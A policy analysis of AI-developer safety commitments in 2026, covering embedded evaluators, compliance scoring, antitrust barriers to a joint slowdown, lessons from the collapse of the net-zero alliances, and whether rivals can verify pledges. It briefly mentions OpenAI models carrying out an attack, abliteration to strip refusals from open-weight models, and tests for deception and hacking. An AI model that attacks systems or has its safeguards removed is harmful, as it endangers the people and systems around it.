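1. Each frontier AI developer gives a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks.
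2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He concedes that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, with some way of verifying it.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did, and called on governments to require the same of other companies. In the threshold model, its threshold was 0. It could act alone because embedded evaluators take some staff time and reduce secrecy, but don't by themselves make a company slower than its competitors. The second step can't start with one firm acting alone, because a developer that limited its own pace would have the same problem as the whaling captains who limited their catch while others did not.

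The replies came within days. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed with the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Praise for the idea is a separate matter from a promise to do something about it:

| Person | View of a joint slowdown | Promise in reply to the essay | Accord, 29 September |
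|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed it | Embedded evaluators, whatever others do | Signed |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed | To match Anthropic's evaluators | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Agreed ("Dario is right") | None | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Endorsed the idea | None | Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, signed |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Saw no need for it | None | Signed |
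| Donald Trump, US president | Rejected it | None | Signed |

Altman's reply is unusually direct evidence that one firm's promise can lead to another's. In most industries researchers have to infer such influence from timing, but Altman named the rival's commitment and said OpenAI would match it. Still, OpenAI might have made a similar promise a month later even if Amodei had written nothing, because its models had carried out the attack he described and promising outside scrutiny was an obvious way to reassure customers and officials.

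Musk and Hassabis agreed with the essay but promised nothing. An endorsement is easy to give and leaves the speaker free to wait, so it would be a mistake to count the four sympathetic executives as a coalition of four when only two companies had committed, and to just one step.

Trump's position mattered for the second step because Amodei had said that developers couldn't take it without government support. Axios reported in September 2026 that Trump had said a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. At the end of that month he hosted the signing of the Accord, which doesn't limit the pace of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

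The administration was already talking to these companies, so the Accord may not have been the next stage of the same cascade, even though two companies became six in 17 days. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that in early August the administration called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to the White House to clear up confusion about how it regulated frontier models. Five of the six eventual signatories attended that meeting, more than a month before the essay. The government may have produced the Accord without any help from Amodei, though the public argument probably made it harder for a large developer to stay away.

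Meta's signing is consistent with Zuckerberg's earlier statements, since the Accord requires outside evaluation but no slowdown. The day after signing, he called it "a significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American lab had committed to internal controls and audits.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

The best evidence on compliance concerns the oldest of these pledges, the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company has outsiders test its models. Two of the four researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and all four researchers settled the disagreements together.

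Companies satisfied 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Somebody who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and the other five each met at most two of the three indicators. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be closer, because with those scores the average can't exceed about 21%.

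Some of the other scores overstate what the companies did. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half of the signatories received full points because they made no models that produce sound or images. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their testing agreements. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

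The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the two-month head start explains the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before scoring. They suspect that the first group's ordinary business fitted the commitments better. The gap resembles the pattern among American electric utilities, whose late joiners tended to cooperate only symbolically.

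One company's score offers some support for that suspicion. The six early signatories that belong to the Frontier Model Forum average 74%. The seventh, Inflection, isn't a member and scored 37%, below the later group's average. If signing early made companies more diligent, Inflection should have done better. More likely, large frontier AI developers were already testing and documenting their models, and the White House recruited most of them first. The Forum's published advice on carrying out such commitments may also have helped its members, but the scores aren't enough to distinguish the effect of that advice from differences in the kind of company that joins.

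A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some commitments also made little sense for signatories that mostly use other companies' models. A high score is also limited evidence, because a published document can show that a practice exists without showing how well it works.

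The scores also don't measure depth, meaning how much signing changed what a company did. OpenAI satisfied 25 of the 30 indicators, but it might have satisfied the same 25 without signing anything. To measure depth, researchers would need to know what each company did before July 2023 and what comparable companies did without signing. There are few such companies, because almost every large American developer signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they have changed.

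Later assessments cover more recent conduct but measure different things. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a framework with limits on severe risk by February 2025. Twenty had signed, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* graded eight developers on their overall safety practices. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including three Chinese companies, were in the D range. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its grades depend on the judgement of the experts it chose. Neither assessment repeats the White House study, so they don't show whether the average of 53% has risen.

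### Fewer signatures or weaker promises?

AI pledges have attracted signatories fairly easily. The White House list grew from 7 to 16 and the Seoul list from 16 to 20, and each of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum has signed at least three of the five texts in the second table. If the pledges have stalled, it is in how much they require of signatories.

Outside evaluation is the easiest promise to compare because companies made it at three levels of strength in the autumn of 2026. Two companies promised evaluators lasting access like an employee's. Six promised to work with an outside auditor who would check their safety controls. Ten promised to support evaluation where they considered it appropriate. More companies made the weaker promises, as Barrett's model would predict if stronger promises are more burdensome to keep.

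Google and Meta accepted the middle version but not the weakest one, so the burden of a commitment can't fully explain who signs. Google had also accepted heavier duties under the EU code. Both companies may have preferred not to join a French initiative that their own government hadn't signed, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same choice and joined. The ten signatories also include companies such as Synthesia, which makes AI video tools and has little in common with a frontier developer. Their signatures add little coverage of the most capable models.

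The Seoul commitments look like a stronger exception. Twenty companies promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", and on paper no later text is as demanding. But each company sets its own limits, decides how to measure the risk and judges whether its safeguards are enough, so a firm can make its commitment shallow if it wants to. In the earlier models, an organiser fixes the depth before anybody signs, whereas each Seoul signatory chose its own depth afterwards. This helps to explain why so many companies accepted such a demanding promise, and why eight of them had no published framework in METR's count.

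The EU code comes closer to setting a fixed level of commitment, because officials can compare a company's conduct with a detailed text and fine it under the AI Act. Of the large American developers, Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only one chapter. The Act gave most companies a reason to sign, since they had to comply with it anyway, but it also discouraged signing by attaching consequences to a signature.

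The threat of a new law explains less about the Accord. Trump had resisted calls for AI rules, and the companies agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" at some point. They had other reasons to please the administration, which had restricted frontier models that summer with little explanation. The Accord also required few changes, since most of the companies already tested their models and had some internal oversight. The main additions were the auditor and the board committee.

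Governments usually approached a group of companies and announced them together, which spared each one the risk of signing alone. None of the commitments gained signatories one at a time until they reached critical mass. Recruiting companies as a group works well for getting many signatures but is less suited to strengthening a commitment, because an official who wants every company to sign has a reason to agree to wording that even the most reluctant one will accept. The use of embedded evaluators, by contrast, began with a single company, and one other followed.

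### Chinese and open-weight developers

The Western lists contain few Chinese companies. Zhipu signed at Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but METR's count of 12 companies with published frameworks includes none of the three. No Chinese developer signed the White House commitments or the Paris Call.

Seventeen Chinese companies agreed to commitments that China's AI industry alliance published in December 2024. They promised one another to set up safety teams, test their models for severe risks and be more open about what the models can do. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, argued in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that these commitments resemble the Seoul ones. But the two groups of signatories don't check each other's compliance, and a Western developer worried about losing ground to DeepSeek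 gains little from a promise it can't verify. China also has binding rules for AI services offered to the public, but they deal mostly with content and social effects, and less with losing control of a model.

How much this gap matters depends on what a pledge is for. Pooling money for better safety tests works like the whaling captains' lighthouse, because companies that don't contribute do no harm to the effort. A company's promise to prevent its own models from breaking into other systems also works even if some developers don't sign, since each careful developer removes one source of accidents.

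A promise not to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is more like DNA screening, because an attacker needs only one capable model without safeguards. A joint slowdown lies somewhere in between. If the developers outside it are a year behind, the members can slow down for some months before anyone overtakes them. They have less time if the outsiders are closer, and the gap shrinks as the members slow down.

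Open-weight models make coverage harder to define. Their developers, including many in China, publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. A skilled user can then alter the weights to stop the model refusing dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration. The Paris Call mentions abliteration by name. Its signatories include Mistral, which publishes many of its models, and Hugging Face, which hosts thousands made by others.

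Developers that sign the Paris Call promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", but a company that has released a model's weights no longer controls the copies. An open-weight developer can therefore keep every promise in the Call while thousands of people run its model with the safeguards removed. For these companies, the important decision comes before release, when they can still test the model and hold it back. The Call requires them to disclose the risks they know about at that point, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which they must withhold the weights.

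## Competition law as a barrier to joining and a reason to leave

A developer can delay a model for six months on its own without breaking competition law, but if it agrees with five rivals that they will all delay, each of them risks a lawsuit. Firms that fear losing business to competitors if they delay alone therefore want a joint commitment, which is the hardest kind to defend in court.

### Deciding alone and deciding together

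Since 1890, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, has prohibited agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. A firm that acts alone has made no agreement, so Section 1 doesn't cover its decision.

The distinction depends on whether customers can switch to a rival. If developer A slows down alone, a customer who wants a more capable model can buy one from B, and A finds out how much its customers value the extra safety. If all six developers slow down together, the customer has no other developer to turn to. In the earlier formula, the rivalry term s(n − m) falls to 0 once every firm has joined. This loss of rivalry makes full membership attractive to the firms and also worries competition lawyers.

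Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means that judges don't consider the firms' reasons for them. A warning about hackers helps each firm improve its own product and leaves it free to sell as much as it likes, whereas an agreed release date takes away one of its decisions about output. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, distinguishes developers that invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables from developers that agree to slow down together.

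Good intentions have seldom persuaded courts to allow a limit on output. An engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as Felstead recounts. In 1990 the Court also ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new cases from poor defendants until the city raised their fees, although better pay might have improved the defendants' representation. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because most of the people at risk never bought anything from the developers.

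Firms have a promising argument in the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which lets competitors accept a limit that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks this doctrine protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe and that such agreements increase output. The argument is weaker if slowing down is the purpose of the agreement instead of a side effect. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the AI companies had trapped themselves with their wording, and that they could have stressed joint work on safety protocols and presented slower releases as a consequence.

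Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times the harm they suffered, and each firm in a conspiracy can be liable for the whole sum. In the six-firm example, each firm gains 14 if all six join. A 10% chance of having to pay 150 would cost a firm 15 on average, so joining would no longer be worthwhile even with full participation.

Wider coverage can also make a pledge harder to defend under competition law. Under the rule of reason, an agreement among firms with a tenth of the market can do customers little harm because they can buy elsewhere. Customers lose that option when the agreement covers every leading firm, so recruiting the last holdout may increase the legal risk.

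### Car makers that agreed not to do better

European law has a similar rule, and in July 2021 the European Commission used it against an agreement about pollution equipment. Daimler, BMW and three companies in the Volkswagen group had met regularly to discuss a system that injects a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. Between 2009 and 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. A car with a bigger tank could have cleaned its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required, and the Commission found that they had colluded to avoid competing on this.

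The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen about €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based entirely on limiting technical development, with no price-fixing or dividing up of customers.

The Commission also told the companies that they could standardise the filler neck through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop dosing software together. These parts of their cooperation had raised no concern, and none of them stopped any company from selling a cleaner car.

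A safety pledge is therefore much easier to defend if it sets a minimum that members may exceed. Six developers could agree to run at least ten days of outside tests on each model, but an understanding that none would run more than ten would resemble the agreement on tank sizes. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former senior official in the antitrust division, similarly warns that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could count as collusion to hold down quality.

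Agreeing to exceed a legal minimum can also draw antitrust scrutiny. In 2019 the US Justice Department investigated Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen after they agreed with California on stricter emission limits than the Trump administration wanted. The department closed the case in early 2020 without taking action, but the companies still had to respond to the investigation.

### The insurers' alliance

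Eight large insurers and reinsurers, including AXA, Allianz, Munich Re and Swiss Re, launched the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021. Members promised to cut the emissions connected with the policies they sold to net zero by 2050. The alliance grew to about 30 members. In January 2023 it published a method for setting targets, and members had until the end of July to publish their first targets.

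Munich Re left on 31 March 2023, saying that insurers had little room to pursue climate goals collectively without material antitrust risk. Zurich and Hannover Re followed in April. On 15 May, 23 Republican state attorneys general wrote to the alliance's members, questioning whether their cooperation was legal and demanding documents. Swiss Re, AXA, Allianz and SCOR all left within two weeks. By the end of May, six of the eight founders had left.

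In July the alliance announced that members no longer had to set or publish targets. By then it had only about a dozen members. It closed in April 2024, and the UN Environment Programme replaced it with a discussion forum.

### The banks' alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance lasted longer. Its members promised to align their lending with net zero emissions by 2050 and to set targets for 2030 or sooner.

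| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | 43 banks launch the alliance |
| October 2022 | 19 state attorneys general demand documents from six large American members |
| 2024 | Membership passes 140, with about 40% of the world's banking assets |
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| By 7 January 2025 | Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase leave |
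| January–March 2025 | Canada's largest banks and several Japanese ones leave |
| April 2025 | The remaining members vote to loosen the rules |
| July–August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| 3 October 2025 | The alliance ends its operations |

The umbrella group for the financial alliances made its first concession in October 2022, well before the American banks left, when it stopped requiring members to meet the standards of Race to Zero, a stricter UN campaign. Large American banks had reportedly considered quitting over the legal risk. In April 2025 the banking alliance dropped its requirement that members align with a 1.5°C limit on global warming and made its binding guidelines advisory.

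Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in ethical lending, left because the weaker rules fell short of its ambitions. An alliance that loosens its terms to keep reluctant members can lose committed ones, whose departure makes the label less valuable to the rest.

### How a cascade runs backwards

Thresholds apply to leaving as well as joining. Suppose a pledge has six members. The first would stay even if it were alone, the second needs at least one other member to stay, the third needs at least two, and so on up to the sixth, which needs all five others. While all six are members, every threshold is met and no firm leaves.

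A legal threat then drives out the most committed firm, which needs no others in the pledge. Each of the remaining five now sees only four others, so the firm that needs five leaves. The firm that needs four goes next, and the departures continue until nobody is left. If the threat had instead driven out the most hesitant firm, which needs five others, the other five would have stayed, because none of them needs more than four others.

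An organiser can stop the collapse by weakening the terms. If softer rules mean that each remaining firm needs one fewer fellow member to stay, the departures end. Softening the rules after the first exit keeps five members, but waiting until after the third keeps only three. This works only if firms are leaving because of what the rules require, and won't help if membership itself exposes them to a lawsuit.

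The six American banks left within about a month of one another. This may have been a cascade, with some departures prompting others, but all six could also have been responding independently to the Trump administration, which was due to take office on 20 January 2025. It is similarly hard to tell whether companies set net zero targets because others had or because they were all responding to the same outside events.

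### Law, politics or cost?

Nobody can fully separate the causes of the two collapses, though the order of events rules out some simple explanations. The letter from the attorneys general can't have started the insurers' exits, because three members had already left. It probably accelerated them, since four founders left within two weeks of it. The deadline for targets was also approaching, so a member that found the targets too costly had a reason to leave then and could blame the law.

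Allianz, AXA and Swiss Re left the insurance alliance but stayed in a sister alliance that set climate targets for large investors. This suggests that they had not simply tired of climate commitments, since they would then probably have left both. A joint promise about which customers to insure carried more legal risk than the investors' targets, because the members competed to sell insurance and a customer could accuse them of a boycott.

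Legal fears explain less about why the banks left the alliance. The likelihood that somebody would use the Sherman Act against its members rose between 2021 and December 2024, although the Act did not change and no court had ruled against the alliance. In November 2024 Texas and several other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production, and a judge later let most of the case proceed. The banks also faced pressure unrelated to competition law. Texas could exclude banks that it considered hostile to oil companies from state business, and its attorney general dropped reviews of several banks after they left the alliance.

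HSBC, Barclays and UBS left after the alliance had made its rules much easier to meet, so the burden of those rules is a poor explanation for their exits. By then most of the large American banks had left, and the benefits of membership had shrunk. Several American banks had also left the Equator Principles in early 2024, so the election that November can't explain the whole retreat.

The two alliances show that legal pressure can break up a coalition without a court ruling. They are weaker evidence of how a court would have ruled, because the members left before any court decided.

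### A request for a narrow waiver

The same question arose for AI companies in September 2026. In his essay calling for the industry to pace development, Amodei wrote that the US government didn't need to take part in safety discussions between competitors, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Officials, rivals and a group of customers responded within a week.

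Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He argued that such companies want barriers to protect them from challengers. The Indian Express reports that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the rules "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Cohere later signed the Paris Call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, so Gomez evidently didn't oppose every joint commitment.

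OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. Altman also wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he was considering whether to update official guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* later reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The companies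 may have done so after Woodward spoke. Whether the request was "narrow" or "broad" was disputed.

Some of the disagreement comes from people discussing different activities. Lehane was talking about safety work already under way. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Amodei's plan went further, since its second step included limits on the pace of development. Holland & Knight says such limits might cover the computing power used in training and the use of AI to improve AI, among other things. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, official guidance from 2014 supports sharing technical information about threats, but doesn't settle whether rivals can coordinate their pace, capabilities or release dates.

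### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four paying users of AI models sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, which the complaint calls SpaceXAI, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscribers will get less for their money. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they object to rivals agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing its own progress for safety. The complaint also cites the employees' July statement as an early stage of the coordination.

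The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Three executives praised Amodei's proposal the day he made it, but the only promise any of them made in response was about outside evaluators, not speed. American courts have long held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't prove a conspiracy. Companies and their employees are also generally free to join together in asking the government for new policies.

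Proving harm may be just as hard. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that another federal judge recently dismissed a claim that Google's agreements had held back innovation in search, because the plaintiffs offered no evidence that better search options would have existed without them. AI subscribers would have to show that better models would have reached them sooner.

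Even a weak case can discourage companies from joining a pledge. The lawsuit came six days after the essay, before the companies had agreed on any limit. The lawsuit also makes public replies riskier. A company that says it will match a named rival's promise may encourage a third company to join, but a plaintiff's lawyer can also quote that statement against it.

### Bills and guidance by late 2026

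Members of Congress had been working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Earlier in 2026, senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and their allies in the House promoted the CATS Act, which would remove antitrust barriers to sharing information about AI threats. In a statement from the Office of Senator Banks (2026), a Google executive welcomed "clear rules of the road" for sharing this information and for work on standards.

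Latta's House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, would have protected companies that exchange information solely to coordinate strategies for reducing AI security risks, including strategies that rely on delay. That comes much closer to protecting an agreed slowdown than protecting information sharing alone. By mid-October, Congress had still passed no federal AI law and was out of session until after the midterm elections.

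Anthropic's draft bill, described in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, would let the government ask a judge to suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. A developer that obeys a court order isn't conspiring with its competitors. For this reason, Felstead considers a legal duty to stop at set levels of capability the cleanest solution, though he doubts that Congress will soon create one. The draft bill falls far short of a general slowdown, because it would apply only to particular dangerous models.

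The antitrust agencies can act without Congress. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that they were already rewriting their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000. The Justice Department can also issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a specific proposal. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it promised these answers within a week and cleared companies to work together on medical supplies. Those companies wanted to increase supply, however, while a developer would be asking for permission to reduce it.

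In mid-November, lawyers were still debating whether the agencies should issue guidance on AI safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts on its panel opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance or prompt review letters. One said industries have long used safety as a cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted, because of the engineers' case, that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition at all.

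Official reassurance does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, although a court may find it persuasive. It can also change when leadership changes. By September the antitrust division was under its third leader of the year, and a fourth had been nominated.

The White House Accord adds to the legal uncertainty. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the six signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. A prosecutor would find it awkward to challenge meetings that the president had encouraged. But in 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from oil companies that had bought surplus petrol to support its price, ruling that the tacit approval of federal officials gave them no immunity. An American waiver also would not bind the European Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of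 its worldwide turnover.

### Which AI commitments are riskiest?

No court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the older cases and the lawyers' analyses.

| Commitment | Legal risk | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incidents and threats | Low | Revealing prices, customers or release plans as well |
| Common tests | Fairly low | Designing the tests so that newcomers can't pass |
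| Common safeguards | Moderate | Agreeing not to exceed them |
| Agreed release limits | High | Setting fixed dates or quotas without any link to a test |
| A joint pause | Highest | Binding promises with penalties for resuming early |

Developers already do some of the work in the first two rows. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) gives examples that include an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum and an exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

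A commitment with little legal risk can become riskier if members also promise to act on what they learn. For example, developers could use the register described earlier to share information about users who tried to misuse a model. Telling a competitor about a new method of attack is ordinary threat sharing, but if all six developers also promise to refuse service to anyone on the register, a banned customer could call it a boycott. The developers would be safer if each received the warnings and decided for itself whom to serve.

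The legal risk of a pause also depends on its design. Felstead compares several versions of Alaga and Schuett's plan for pausing after a model fails a test. If each developer decides for itself, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that the others will stop. If they sign a formal agreement, it may be illegal per se. In an intermediate version, each developer makes a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend than a formal agreement, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

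The conditional pledges described earlier have the same problem, because six signed copies left with a neutral body would be strong evidence of an agreement. In Felstead's analysis, commitment, notification, verification and penalties make a pause more likely to hold, but they also help a plaintiff prove that it exists.

### Obstacle or excuse?

There is a strong argument that competition law is a real obstacle to a joint pause. The pause would be an agreement to limit output, which courts may condemn without considering how dangerous the models are. Even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation. According to Clubic, a federal investigation could involve millions of pages of documents, testimony from executives and the seizure of hundreds of employees' devices. The insurers left their alliance under a much milder threat. A company can lawfully pause alone, but it would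 still lose ground to rivals that continue.

Those who see competition law as an excuse point first to what companies can do without an agreement. Any developer can give evaluators access, lengthen its tests or hold back a model, and competitors can already share warnings. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The market leaders would also benefit from an exemption that let them set the pace of development together. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse".

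The critics have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies that asked for help, and the Trump administration opposed a slowdown whether or not it was legal. The fact that a company could profit from an exemption also does not show that its lawyers' fears are false.

Whether competition law is a convincing reason not to join depends on what the commitment requires. It is a credible reason to refuse a binding limit on releases, but a poor excuse for not sharing incidents or publishing tests, since a company's rivals already do similar things openly. The law therefore obstructs deep commitments, which almost no developers have signed, more than the shallow ones that many already have.

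A developer could test whether competition law prevents a pause by sending the Justice Department a written plan for a specific, limited one and publishing the reply. A rejection would show that the law, or at least the department's reading of it, was an obstacle. Approval would remove one reason for refusing to join, although it wouldn't prevent another group of subscribers from suing.

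## Commitments that outsiders cannot check

Even if Congress removed the legal obstacles and six developers agreed to limit how fast they train new models, each would still need to know whether the other five were complying. Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders can't see most of what it trains and uses internally. This secrecy makes cheating more tempting and honest firms more reluctant to sign.

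### How good does detection have to be?

In the six-firm example with strong rivalry, a member of a full coalition gets 14, while a firm that cheats undetected gets 80. Suppose that if the others notice, they end the pledge at once and everyone gets 0. If they notice with probability q, a cheat gets 80(1 − q) on average, so cheating is unprofitable when

80(1 − q) ≤ 14, or q ≥ 1 − 14/80

That is about 83%. Without rivalry, the pledge stops at three members, who get 2 each, and a member that cheats undetected gets 8, so the same calculation gives 1 − 2/8, or 75%. In both cases the other members can credibly threaten to end the pledge, because they would lose by continuing without the cheat. These percentages come from invented payoffs, so they don't estimate how well anyone needs to inspect a real AI company.

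Secrecy also affects firms that have no intention of cheating. Suppose developer A means to comply and thinks each of its five rivals will do so with probability h. Under strong rivalry, a rival that secretly cheats costs A 16, made up of 4 in lost safety and 12 in lost business. A therefore expects

14 − 5 × 16 × (1 − h) = 80h − 66

A expects to gain from signing only if h, the chance it gives each rival of keeping its word, is more than about 83%. At 75%, it expects to lose 6 and will refuse to sign, even if all five rivals are in fact honest.

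A pledge that lasts for years can work with weaker detection, because a firm that cheats must avoid detection every year. If a firm values each year 90% as much as the one before, and detection ends the pledge for good, a 32% chance of detection each year is enough to deter cheating. But the members would rather restart the pledge than give up 14 a year forever, as Barrett argued about repeated play. A milder punishment would need better detection.

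False alarms are a separate danger. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest firm 5% of the time, they will accuse at least one of six honest firms about 26% of the time. If every accusation ended the pledge, it would collapse that often even if nobody cheated, so members need a way to investigate before they react.

### What can a rival see?

The table ranks five commitments from easiest to hardest for a competitor to check. The order is a judgement, and the middle three differ only slightly in difficulty.

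| Commitment | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a policy | The text and its earlier versions | Everyone |
| Testing before release | Test records and outside testers' reports | The developer and its testers, though rivals can test the model after release |
| Security of model weights | Access records and the results of trial break-ins | The developer and any security firm it hires |
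| Safeguards on internal use | Monitoring records and incident reports | The developer and a few outside evaluators |
| Pace of training | Training records, computing budgets and research plans | The developer, with fragments visible to its suppliers |

Outsiders can compare versions of a published policy to see whether it has changed, but the comparison can't show whether a company's staff follow it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the latest policy no longer contained the promise. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old text, that its website linked to a document discussing the change, and that the new policy defined which capabilities would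 trigger the fourth level. The two sides disagreed about how much the change mattered, but both could cite the same documents.

Testing before release usually produces a report, but readers can't easily tell how thorough the tests were. OpenAI writes that outside teams have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4, and that their tests of GPT-5 covered deception and hacking, among other dangers. The time allowed can be very short. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four days. Under AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. A company could meet a pledge that required only "outside testing" by allowing either four days or 20.

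Competitors can also test each other's products. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Anthropic looked for broad patterns of behaviour instead of making precise numerical comparisons, partly because it couldn't use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. A rival can find bad behaviour in a released product this way, but it can't learn which tests the developer ran before release or what the developer's unreleased models can do.

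The security of model weights is harder to check because a company that described its defences in full would help thieves. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that Anthropic planned to sweep its offices for hidden surveillance devices and confirmed it had built an in-house security team. Competitors have to take the company's word for both. A trusted specialist could try to break in and publish only the result, which would be more convincing than a list of precautions.

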